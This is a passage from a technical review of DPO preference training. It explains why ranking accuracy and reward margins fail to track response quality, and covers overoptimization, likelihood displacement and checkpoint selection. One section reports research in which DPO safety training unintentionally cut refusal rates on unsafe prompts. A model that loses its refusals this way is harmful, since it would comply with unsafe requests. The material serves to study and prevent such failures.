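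Such declines conflict with a rule that Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) derive in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* for how an update changes a response's probability. The rule compares how often people prefer the response with how often the model's current implicit rewards predict they will, both averaged over the alternatives the response is paired with in the data. The response's probability rises if people prefer it more often than predicted, falls if they prefer it less often, and stays the same if the two averages are equal.

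If 70% of raters prefer the chosen response in the running example, then under the rule its probability should rise until the implicit rewards also predict a 70% preference, and then stop, even though the rejected response is still more probable. The direction of an update therefore depends on the model's current preference prediction, not on which response it is more likely to produce.

With one label per pair, the observed preference for the chosen response is 100% and the predicted preference is always lower, so the rule implies that chosen responses should become more probable at every step. In the GPT-2 Medium run, they became less probable on average. A related theorem of Pan and colleagues says that an update leaves the probability of any response outside the dataset unchanged. Neither result can hold in general for an ordinary network, because all responses share the same parameters.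 They are better read as describing how a pair's own comparisons would change the probabilities of its responses if other pairs had no effect.

### Whether label noise explains the uncorrected pairs

Some wrong rankings may not need correcting because the label is wrong. In the piano pair, the user wants to put a piano out of tune, and a rater could reasonably prefer the warning to the joke. The dataset has only one label for this pair, so it doesn't show how many other raters would share that preference.

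However, label noise is unlikely to account for most of the uncorrected pairs. Suppose a quarter of all labels are wrong. The reference model's rankings agree with the labels about half the time, so they seem to have little to do with quality, and roughly a quarter of the misranked pairs would have wrong labels. If training flips fewer than 10% of the misranked pairs, at least 65% of all misranked pairs would have correct labels and still be misranked after training.

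The most direct test of label noise comes from Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They first showed that some preference pairs are consistently harder to learn than others. They trained four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters ten times each, on different subsets of the data, and recorded when each of 300 test pairs reached and kept a reward margin above 0.4. The pairs reached this point in a similar order across runs, which suggests that difficulty is largely a property of the pair rather than of chance in training.

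Gao and colleagues sorted the training pairs by difficulty, measured as the DPO loss under models that had not trained on the pair. Training Mistral 7B on the hardest pairs made its responses worse, and reversing the labels of the hardest 40% did not prevent the decline. They conclude that label noise is not the main cause.

The test makes it unlikely that most of the hard pairs have wrong labels, but it can't rule out that a large minority do. If 30% of these labels were wrong, reversing every label would make 70% wrong. The test also used a small, carefully curated dataset, where errors should be least common. On UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabeled pairs, including the hard pairs did more damage.

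Difficulty in this sense also differs from a wrong raw ranking. At a beta of 0.01, which Gao and colleagues used in their main experiments, the log-ratio must rise by 40 nats to reach a margin of 0.4. That increase would correct the running example, which has a gap of 10, but not the VPN pair. At a beta of 0.1, the same margin requires an increase of only 4 nats, which would leave both pairs in the wrong order.

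A training method can distinguish mislabeled pairs from hard but correctly labeled ones in favorable conditions. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a version of DPO that gives less weight to labels that appear unreliable. In a simulation where annotators made mistakes only on clear-cut comparisons, this method flagged 95% of the wrong labels and 0.8% of the correct ones. In other tests with known errors, only 26% to 51% of its total correction fell on mislabeled pairs, and the rest fell on correctly labeled ones.

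A method that forces every ranking to match its label also enforces the wrong labels. Yuan and colleagues' modified loss pushes harder on pairs that the reference model ranks against their labels, and they acknowledge that this may amplify noise when the reference model is right and the label is wrong. Standard DPO tends to keep the reference model's order, which gives some protection against wrong labels but also preserves the reference model's mistakes.

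### Reference models trained on rejected responses

In most of these experiments, it is unclear how much of the reference gap reflects a tendency toward worse responses and how much reflects length or wording. Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating that tendency by training the reference model to imitate rejected responses. Before DPO began, the models they fine-tuned on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% and 40% of the data misranked 53.2%, 56.9% and 60.1% of pairs, respectively.

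During DPO on the remaining data, Yang and colleagues tracked the share of pairs that had improved relative to the reference model but were still in the wrong order. This share rises from zero as misranked pairs begin to improve, then falls as some of them reach the correct order. Under DPO the decline stalls, which they attribute to many pairs getting stuck just short of the correct order. With their corrected objective, the share drops quickly.

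The weakening gradient, which Yang and colleagues blame for the stall, can explain it only for pairs with large gaps. A learning rate that decays toward zero, which is common in DPO training, would also flatten the curve late in a run.

The tracked share also misses some wrong rankings, because it leaves out pairs that have become worse than they were under the reference model, as the three hardest pairs did in the Pythia runs. A pair can therefore leave the count by getting worse as well as by becoming correctly ranked. More than half of all pairs start out misranked, but the share stays below 40% in the plotted runs, so at any given time many of the initially misranked pairs must have become correctly ranked, gotten worse or not yet improved.

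The more data Yang and colleagues used to weaken the reference model, the less they had left for DPO. They ran DPO on 80% of the data when starting from the strongest reference model and on 60% when starting from the weakest, so differences between the three corruption levels could come partly from the amount of training.

Even so, the experiment extends the 2024 finding to pairs that the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B generated before the extra fine-tuning. The test is not fully on-policy, because the weakened models did not generate the responses they were trained on.

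Evidence on larger models is less direct. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models on increasing shares of a dataset, starting with the easiest pairs, and used a reward model to judge the results. The 3-billion-parameter model did best with the easiest 64% of pairs, and the 14-billion-parameter model with the easiest 81%. Larger models may therefore be able to learn from pairs that are too difficult for smaller ones. This does not show that they also correct more raw rankings, because a larger model can still assign a long answer a much lower total probability than a short one.

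## How accuracy and win rate move against each other

Correcting more rankings helps a model's users only if the model also writes better responses. Researchers usually measure response quality by the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the model's responses to a fixed set of comparison responses. The judge is usually another language model, since human judgments are expensive. In most experiments that track both measures, ranking accuracy doesn't predict the win rate. It would be a convenient substitute if it did, because measuring accuracy takes only a pass over existing pairs, while measuring a win rate requires the model to write new text.

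### Implicit-reward accuracy across many runs

The largest comparison uses implicit-reward accuracy, the kind shown in training logs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, a dataset of 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They tried seven values of beta with each of three objectives, DPO, IPO and SLiC (a hinge loss on the reward margin). They trained for one epoch and evaluated several checkpoints. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the dataset's human-written summaries.

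With DPO and SLiC, implicit-reward accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. With IPO there was a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both classified pairs better and wrote better summaries. The correlation disappeared among models of the same size, so it can't help a developer pick the best of several runs of one model.

The loss predicted win rate no better than accuracy did. This is less surprising, because losses from runs with different betas are not on the same scale. The trained policy in the running example has a loss of 0.513 at a beta of 0.1, but the same policy would have a loss of 0.673 at 0.01 and 0.127 at 0.5. Implicit-reward accuracy doesn't have this problem, since beta changes the size of the margin but not its sign.

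The policy's KL divergence from the reference model did predict the win rate. As the divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell, which Rafailov and colleagues call overoptimization. Runs with a small beta, which constrains the policy weakly, often reached their best win rate a quarter of the way through the epoch and then got worse. At a batch size of 128, that is about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. The checkpoints were too far apart to locate the peak more exactly.

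Implicit-reward accuracy doesn't measure this distance, because it depends only on whether the log-ratio rose, not on how much. In the running example, the pair would count as correct whether the log-ratio rose by 4 nats or 40. Under ranking accuracy, the pair would be incorrect after a rise of 4, which leaves the log-ratio at -6, and correct after a rise of 40, which brings it to +30. But a policy that has moved ten times as far on every pair may write very different, and possibly much worse, text.

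Two quantities can be related even when their correlation is near zero. Suppose five checkpoints from one run have accuracies of 52%, 56%, 60%, 64% and 68%, and win rates of 40%, 50%, 54%, 50% and 40%. The correlation across all five is zero, but it is 0.97 for the first three and -0.97 for the last three. Pooling many checkpoints and betas could hide a pattern like this, so it helps to follow a single run.

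### Ranking accuracy within a single run

Chen and colleagues tracked win rate and ranking accuracy while training Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF, using the same settings as in their experiment on flipped rankings. At successive checkpoints, they had GPT-4 compare the model's responses to 500 training prompts with those of the reference model.

Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together until the model's weights had moved a certain distance from their starting values. After that, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. The test loss was still falling at that point, so this was not overfitting in the usual sense. Because all the checkpoints came from one run with one beta, this is better evidence against using the loss as a guide to quality than the pooled comparison by Rafailov and colleagues.

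The measurements stop at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, so the win rate peaked before then. Developers commonly keep the lowest-loss checkpoint, but here its win rate had already fallen below the peak. Few of the initially misranked pairs had been corrected by that checkpoint, so training longer to correct them would probably have made the responses worse.

This result comes from one small 2023 model on one dataset, and Chen and colleagues plot it without reporting a correlation coefficient. The general shape is credible because Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in win rate on a different task, but the exact point at which accuracy and win rate start to diverge may differ in other models.

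### Changing the weight of the reference model

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues varied how strongly the loss depends on the reference model. They multiplied the reference gap by a factor $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\gamma}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(y_w)-\ell_\theta(y_l)+\gamma c]\big)$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 removes the reference model from the loss. The policy now ranks a pair correctly when the pair's loss is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta\gamma c)$. The table shows how $\gamma$ affects the running example and the gradient weight of a mirrored pair that the reference model ranks correctly by 10 nats.

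| $\gamma$ | Starting loss, running example | Loss needed for a correct ranking | Starting weight, running example | Starting weight, mirrored pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.313 | 0.693 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.313 | 0.127 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

Training concentrates on pairs that the reference model misranks when $\gamma$ is low, and on pairs already in the right order when $\gamma$ is high, so one would expect ranking accuracy to be higher at low $\gamma$.

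Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with nine values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 2, for five epochs each, and compared the best model for each value. Ranking accuracy and win rate increased together among models whose weights stayed close to the reference model, but higher ranking accuracy went with a lower win rate among those that moved further away. The two measures also moved in the same direction when $\gamma$ was 1.25 or more, a range that excludes ordinary DPO ($\gamma = 1$).

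Only four of the nine settings are in the range, which is weak evidence of a trend. The two measures can also move in the same direction without both being high. At a $\gamma$ of 2, the loss favors the reference model's order. If raters were evenly split on the running example, the expected loss would be lowest at a log-ratio of -20, twice as far in the reference model's direction as at the start. These runs show that the link between the two measures depends on the reference term, but they don't show that a high $\gamma$ is a good way to train.

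The $\gamma$ experiment compares finished models rather than checkpoints from a single run. The split between accuracy and win rate in that run might have reflected the order of training, such as the model learning easy improvements first. Finding the same split among separately trained models makes that explanation less likely.

### Good classifiers and good writers

Accuracy and win rate diverge more across training methods. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared offline training, which uses a fixed set of pairs, with online training, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs and a separate preference model labels them. Both methods used the IPO loss, so the main difference was the source of the pairs. The experiments used T5 policies with 770 million parameters and four datasets covering summarization,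 helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat.

Tang and colleagues used each policy as a classifier and measured its implicit-reward accuracy. The offline policies reached 60% to 70% on the fixed dataset. The online policies stayed slightly below 50%, no better than guessing, yet they reached higher peak win rates on all four datasets.

Tang and colleagues warn against concluding that classifying pairs well makes a model write worse, because online training never aims at accuracy on a fixed dataset. Online training also relies on a good classifier, the separate preference model, which reached about 70% to 90% accuracy on its training data. Telling good responses from bad ones was still useful for training, but the policy itself didn't need to rank old pairs correctly.

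The more relevant result for DPO users is that Tang and colleagues found little correlation between accuracy and win rate within offline training. They trained with IPO rather than DPO, using default settings and a single run per dataset. They expected DPO to behave similarly, and the DPO results of Rafailov and colleagues support this.

Another experiment tested whether policies could identify the better response in pairs they had generated themselves. In theory, an optimal policy should be able to, because it gives better responses more probability. But none of the policies, including those trained online, did significantly better than guessing. So even an offline policy with 70% accuracy on its dataset could not reliably classify its own responses, which determine its win rate.

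Image generators can also produce good outputs despite near-chance ranking accuracy. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2025) studied text-to-image diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise from a random starting point over many steps. Calculating an image's exact probability would take too much computation, so DPO for these models uses an approximation. An image's implicit reward is higher if the trained model predicts the noise added to that image more accurately than the reference model does.

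The table shows implicit-reward accuracy on 5,000 validation pairs and win rates against the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, averaged over five automated judges. Both use Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of human preferences between images.

| Training method | Implicit-reward accuracy | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, released model | 48.3% | 67.1% |
| Diffusion-KTO, released model | 50.7% | 76.5% |
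| Fine-tuning on preferred images only | 50.7% | 76.8% |
| DSPO | 51.3% | 76.9% |
| Diffusion-DPO with changes by Kang and colleagues | 60.1% | 78.8% |

The first four models clearly beat the original model while classifying pairs at roughly chance level. Fine-tuning on preferred images does about as well as the preference methods DSPO and Diffusion-KTO, even though it uses no rejected images and so doesn't directly train the model to tell them from preferred ones.

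However, the methods fall in the same order in both columns, and the top method leads by a wide margin in accuracy. Kang and colleagues take its higher accuracy as a sign that it captures preferences better. They may be right, but larger gains in accuracy don't consistently come with larger gains in win rate. Between the first two rows, accuracy rises by 2.4 points and the win rate by 9.4. Between the last two, accuracy rises by 8.8 points and the win rate by only 1.9. The accuracies in the middle three rows are too close to rank with confidence, since each has a margin of error of about 1.4 points.

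The implicit reward of an image also depends on how much noise is added and which noise is drawn. Measuring it at a single random noise level would push every accuracy toward 50%. This could explain part of the near-chance results, although the 60.1% result shows that the test can detect a difference. The case is best treated as proof that good outputs don't require high measured accuracy, not as an estimate of how the two are related in language models.

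### How much depends on the judge

A falling win rate could just mean that the judge's preferences differ from those of the people who labeled the pairs. In the HH-RLHF and TL;DR experiments, people chose the preferred responses and a version of GPT-4 judged the new ones. If a policy got better at satisfying the original raters while GPT-4 rated its responses lower, accuracy could rise as win rate fell, even if neither measure was misleading.

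Tang and colleagues ruled out this possibility in their setup. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model and used it both to relabel the training pairs and to judge the policies, so the labels and judgments reflected the same preferences. Accuracy still failed to predict the win rate, which still rose and then fell as the policies moved away from their starting point. Disagreement between raters and judge may contribute to the divergence between accuracy and win rate in the other experiments, but the two can diverge without it.

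Sampling error is a smaller concern, though it differs a lot between the language-model experiments. The last column of the table gives the 95% margin of error for a win rate near 50%.

| Study | Kind of accuracy | Judge | Prompts | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Implicit-reward | GPT-4 Turbo | 256 | 6.1 points |
| Chen and colleagues | Ranking | GPT-4 | 500 | 4.4 points |
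| Tang and colleagues | Implicit-reward | 11B preference model | 2,048 | 2.2 points |

Rafailov and colleagues also measured accuracy on only 256 prompts, and could have missed a modest relationship within a model size because noise in accuracy and win rate weakens any measured correlation between them. But the win rates can't have been too noisy to show any relationship, because they clearly depended on KL divergence.

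The choice of judge matters more for deciding which method is best. In the image experiments, Diffusion-DPO with the changes by Kang and colleagues beat the original model in 90% of comparisons according to PickScore and 65% according to CLIP. Among all the methods they tested on the Pick-a-Pic prompts, this one ranked first under both judges. Plain fine-tuning on preferred images ranked first under a judge of visual appeal, and the released Diffusion-KTO model ranked first under HPSv2. An accuracy that predicted one of these win rates well would not necessarily predict the others.

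### Logged quantities that follow quality more closely

KL divergence is the best-supported alternative to accuracy. Rafailov and colleagues fitted their win rates with a formula that earlier researchers had developed for RLHF:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $R$ is response quality, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. $R$ peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, where its derivative is zero. The typical error of this fit was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself. A quadratic in $d$ fit about as well as this formula, so the data support a rise and fall with distance but do not favor this formula over the quadratic in $d$.

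A developer can't use the formula to decide in advance when to stop training, because estimating $a$ and $b$ requires win rates from both sides of the peak, and those already show roughly where the peak is. The constants also differ between models. Under the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model moved much further from its reference model than the larger ones did and began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no deterioration. KL divergence is more useful as a warning that a run has moved much further from its reference model than earlier successful runs of the same kind.

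Measuring this KL divergence requires sampling from the policy. A rough substitute is already in the logs of libraries such as TRL, namely the average implicit reward of the chosen responses. If the reference model was fine-tuned on the chosen responses, these responses resemble samples from it, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\right]\approx-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

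The right-hand side can't be positive, so the chosen responses should become less probable on average as the policy moves away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues found that as the chosen responses' average reward fell, the win rate first rose and then declined. Their best runs therefore normally had a moderately negative chosen reward.

In more recent work on agents, *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, Tang (2026) concludes that the sign of the chosen reward was a better guide for choosing checkpoints than either the reward margin or the accuracy. Tang trained Qwen3.5-9B for customer-service tasks with 16 DPO configurations. The training pairs came from the model's own attempts, with an action from a successful attempt as the chosen response and the action taken at the same point in a failed attempt as the rejected one.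 Configurations in which the chosen reward stayed positive improved task performance, while those in which it turned negative lost existing abilities despite having larger reward margins.

By this rule, the running example is a warning sign, because its chosen reward is -0.1 even though its margin is +0.4. But applying the rule to the summarization runs would have excluded many of the best checkpoints. The reference model probably explains the difference. Tang selected the chosen actions because they led to success, so they were not a random sample of what the reference model would do, and DPO could make them more probable on average. DPO has much less room to do this when the reference model has already learned to imitate the chosen responses.

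The evidence for the positive-reward rule is also thin. It comes from 161 pairs and one benchmark, which was used both to create the pairs and to test the model. The best configuration raised the average task score from 0.338 to 0.355. In airline and retail, the two areas where the gains were concentrated, 40 tasks improved and 25 got worse. If improvement and decline were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 8% of the time, and that figure doesn't account for choosing the best of 16 configurations. However, the benchmark checks whether the agent completed the task, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's taste.

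### What the logged accuracy can be used for

Logged accuracy is a useful check on training and takes almost no extra compute. When it rises on the training pairs, the model is fitting them. If it stays near 50% there, something is probably wrong, such as swapped labels or a learning rate that is too low. Accuracy on held-out pairs measures whether what the model has learned carries over to new pairs from the same source.

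*Thomson* (2026), which describes training a large model in several stages, reports falling loss and rising accuracy and margins in the logs from two stages of DPO as evidence of effective preference learning. The developers then tested whether DPO had improved the model by sampling responses to held-out tasks and measuring the reward it could reach with different numbers of attempts. The final checkpoint did better than the starting model at every number of attempts, but this comparison can't show whether an intermediate checkpoint would have done better still.

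The logged accuracy is a poor basis for deciding when to stop training or which checkpoint to keep, because it can keep rising after the responses have begun to get worse. Adding ranking accuracy to the logs would not solve this, since it did the same in the Pythia run. Validation loss is unreliable too, because its lowest point can come before or after the best checkpoint. In the Pythia run, the lowest loss came after the best win rate. In the supervised fine-tuning runs of *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026), the loss was lowest near step 600, but two of the five models did best on actual tasks at step 1,396. Those runs did not use DPO, so the problem isn't limited to preference training.

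The safer approach is to save several checkpoints, including some from the first quarter of the epoch, and judge responses sampled from each. A 3-point margin of error on each win rate requires about 1,070 prompts. Because the results are noisy, the checkpoint that scores best will also tend to have an inflated win rate. If five equally good checkpoints were each evaluated independently on 256 prompts, the highest win rate would be 3 to 4 points too high on average. The chosen checkpoint therefore needs a second evaluation on new prompts.

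## Why correct pair rankings do not ensure better responses

Accuracy compares the probabilities the policy assigns to two existing responses per prompt, one chosen and one rejected, while win rate depends on all the responses the policy might generate, weighted by their probability. A policy can therefore improve on one measure and get worse on the other.

### Fixed pairs and newly written responses

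Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue in *Preference learning made easy* that if a model's output is a mix of two other models' outputs, any evaluation should give it the same mix of their scores. Ranking accuracy does not meet this requirement because it counts a pair equally whether the policy writes such responses half the time or never.

They add a second requirement for the simplest case, in which a model always gives the same answer and is compared with one fixed alternative. The more often raters prefer the model's answer, the higher its score should be. They prove that only the win rate, or a version that rescales each preference probability before averaging, meets both requirements. The two requirements together nearly define a win rate, so this result is less surprising than it sounds. It does explain why accuracy on fixed pairs is a poor substitute for win rate. Other measures are still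 useful, because raters can miss factual errors.

Tang and colleagues tested how much it matters that training pairs match what the policy currently generates. They saved every pair from an online run. Training a fresh policy on those pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the updates are the same. When they shuffled the pairs, the policy trained on the same responses and labels, but no longer at the point in training when it was likely to generate those responses. Light shuffling did little harm, but heavier shuffling removed most of the advantage over ordinary offline training, except on the general chat dataset.

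Good pairs were therefore not enough to ensure better responses in most of these runs, which used the IPO loss. The DPO loss has the same limitation because it depends on the policy only through the ratio of the probabilities the policy assigns to the two responses in each pair.

### How a third response can gain

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses: the chosen one, the rejected one and a poor third one that isn't in the dataset. The table shows a reference model and two policies that DPO might produce from it.

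| | Chosen | Rejected | Poor third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Displaced policy | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Improved policy | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the displaced policy, the chosen response has lost half its probability and the rejected one has lost nine tenths. At a beta of 0.1, the implicit rewards are -0.07 and -0.23, so the margin is +0.16 and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.616. The reference model favored the rejected response, but the policy makes the chosen response three times as probable as the rejected one. The pair therefore counts as correct on both measures of accuracy, even though 80% of the policy's outputs are now the poor response.

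The improved policy has the same 3-to-1 ratio as the displaced policy, so their loss, margin and accuracy are identical. If a judge always ranks the chosen response first, the rejected one second and the third response last, and a tie counts as half a win, the improved policy has a win rate of 62% against the reference model and the displaced policy has 23%. The improved policy also has a lower KL divergence from the reference model (0.23 nats, compared with 0.89), which fits the finding that KL divergence predicted win rates when accuracy did not.

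Rafailov and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which the dataset contains one pair twice, with opposite labels, and the reference model gives both responses the same probability. Any policy that also gives them equal probability minimizes the DPO loss, even if it puts nearly all its probability on a third response. Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network on a toy task with a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the pair.

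Training can make a non-preferred output more likely even when the chosen response also gains probability. In a small experiment in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as intended. But a third, non-preferred output, which was already probable after supervised fine-tuning, also became more likely.

The loss permits the displaced policy, but training may not produce it. If each response had its own separately adjustable score, DPO would raise the chosen response's score, lower the rejected one's by the same amount and leave the third one's unchanged. The chosen response's probability could then only rise. In a real network the responses share parameters, so an update that widens the gap between the chosen and rejected scores can also change the third.

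### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for training that lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. The paper calls displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse. The pattern is common, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that report it.

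Researchers had attributed the fall in the chosen response's probability to limited model capacity, long responses or interference between training examples. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications by training on one prompt at a time, with single-token responses. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to answer whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned the models on the chosen tokens, then ran DPO. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

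| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none listed |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | none listed |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none listed |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

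When the chosen and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, the probability that the chosen token lost went to variants of the same word, such as "yes" in lower case or with a space in front. This was harmless, even where the chosen token's probability fell from 0.99 to 0.03. Training did harm when the two tokens meant nearly the same thing. With OLMo, the chosen token "No" started at an average probability of 0.85, which left at most 0.15 for the rejected token "Never", so the pair was typically ranked correctly before DPO began. DPO widened the gap between them and also made the model more likely to answer "Yes".

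The cause is how a language model scores tokens. The model represents the text so far as a vector, called the hidden embedding, and has a vector for each token. A token's score is the inner product of its vector and the hidden embedding, and the scores determine the probabilities. To favor "No" over "Never", DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. This subtraction largely cancels what the two words have in common, including their negative meaning.

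A made-up example with two-dimensional vectors shows the effect. The first number stands for negative meaning and the second for plainness. "No" is (1, 0.5), "Never" is (1.2, -0.5) and "Yes" is (-1, 0.8). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (-0.2, 1). Adding this difference to the hidden embedding raises the score of "No" by 0.3 and lowers that of "Never" by 0.74, but it raises the score of "Yes" by 1.0.

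| Units moved | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| 1 | 80% | 2% | 19% |
| 5 | 20% | under 0.01% | 80% |

Razin and colleagues prove that this is how the probabilities change in a simplified model, in which training adjusts the hidden embeddings directly. For longer responses, their analysis leads to the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over all tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, then

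$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly, which should cause more displacement. To test this, they sorted UltraFeedback pairs by score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and trained a model on each group. Displacement increased with score across all five groups, as predicted. Chosen responses lost the most probability in the groups with the highest scores and gained probability in those with the lowest. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, an earlier proposed measure for spotting harmful pairs, did not predict displacement.

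Length affects this score too. The running example has 110 chosen tokens and 100 rejected tokens. If every hidden embedding were the same unit vector, the example would score -1,100, and swapping the lengths would change the score to +1,000. Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-normalized version to filter data.

### Models that learned to refuse less

Razin and colleagues' most worrying result came from safety training. They tried to train Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, to refuse more. Each model generated two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal or non-refusal, and refusals counted as the better response. When both responses had the same label, a reward model chose the better one.

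After DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The trade-off between refusals and helpfulness that is common in safety training can't explain the drop, because nothing in this dataset rewarded helpfulness.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. In these pairs, as in "No over Never", the model learns to prefer one refusal to another and moves away from refusing. Ranking two refusals correctly also doesn't show how likely the model is to comply.

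Razin and colleagues found the same damage when they trained only on pairs of two non-refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores prevented the drop, which supports their explanation. However, their setting made catastrophic displacement unusually likely, because the training data covered one narrow behavior, most pairs contained near-duplicates, and the main alternative to refusing was what training was meant to prevent.

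### Why the rejected response dominates

Displacement also raises the question of why DPO so often widens the margin by lowering both probabilities instead of raising the chosen one. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, both log-probabilities fell, and the rejected one fell faster.

Their explanation starts from the fact that the logarithm is steepest near zero. The derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability contains the factor $1/\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, which grows without limit as that probability shrinks. In the three-response example, cutting the rejected response from 0.50 to 0.05 adds 2.3 nats to the log-ratio, while raising the chosen response from 0.30 to 1 could add only 1.2. As long as the chosen response keeps some probability, a policy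 can drive the loss to zero by eliminating the rejected one, even if the chosen one becomes less likely.

This argument is weaker for full-length responses. In the running example, the chosen response has a log-probability of -120, so it could in principle gain 120 nats before its probability reaches 1. Training also changes probabilities only indirectly, by adjusting parameters, and the DPO gradient weights the chosen and rejected log-probabilities equally.

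Another asymmetry comes from the network itself. Raising a token's log-probability pushes its score up in proportion to one minus its probability. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses has often already made their tokens likely, so a token with probability 0.9 gets a push of only 0.1. Lowering the log-probability of a rejected token with probability 0.01 gives its score a downward push of 0.99. The same update raises the other tokens' scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely token gains most. Ren and Sutherland identified this concentration of probability, known as the squeezing effect, in 2025, according to *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026).

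Cho and colleagues also found that the combined probability of the two responses fell during training, and conclude that probability moved to responses outside the dataset. They have little direct evidence for this. In the running example, the combined probability is roughly $10^{-48}$, so losing all of it would not visibly change the outputs. The loss matters only if similar responses also become less likely, which Cho and colleagues think is likely but the combined probability doesn't measure.

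Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, studied more directly what shapes the model's own responses. They trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on UltraFeedback and collected the final model's responses to held-out prompts. For earlier checkpoints, they split each update into the part that raises the probability of chosen responses and the part that lowers the probability of rejected ones, and estimated whether each part made the collected responses more likely.

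On prompts like those in the training data, the chosen part produced most of the effect, and the rejected part had no clear effect in this direction. On prompts from HH-RLHF, the chosen part had the larger effect at first, but the rejected part had the larger effect later. A smaller Qwen3 model showed a similar late switch. The rejected response may therefore dominate the change in a pair's log-probabilities without dominating what the model writes. Tracking the two log-probabilities during training can't show which part has more influence on the model's responses, because each log-probability reflects the combined effect of both parts.

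### Accuracy counts signs and ignores sizes

Accuracy doesn't measure the size of a change, so it can be the same after too little training as after too much. Suppose training raises the log-ratio for 75% of pairs and lowers it by the same amount for the other 25%. At a beta of 0.1, the results depend on the size of the shift as follows.

| Shift per pair | Reward margins | Implicit-reward accuracy | Average loss |
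|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | ±0.1 | 75% | 0.669 |
| 10 nats | ±1 | 75% | 0.563 |
| 30 nats | ±3 | 75% | 0.799 |

All three policies have the same implicit-reward accuracy, even though the first has barely changed, the second has nearly the lowest loss possible with these signs, and the third is worse than the untrained model. If the reference model favored one response in every pair by more than 30 nats, ranking accuracy would not change either. The same problem appears in the "No over Never" example, where the pair stays in the right order throughout, but the usual answer is still "No" after one unit of movement and becomes "Yes" after five.

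Larger margins do not reliably indicate better responses. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss. On validation pairs, they tracked the margin, which is the difference between the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses. They used a reward model to estimate the probability that each policy's responses would beat those of models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

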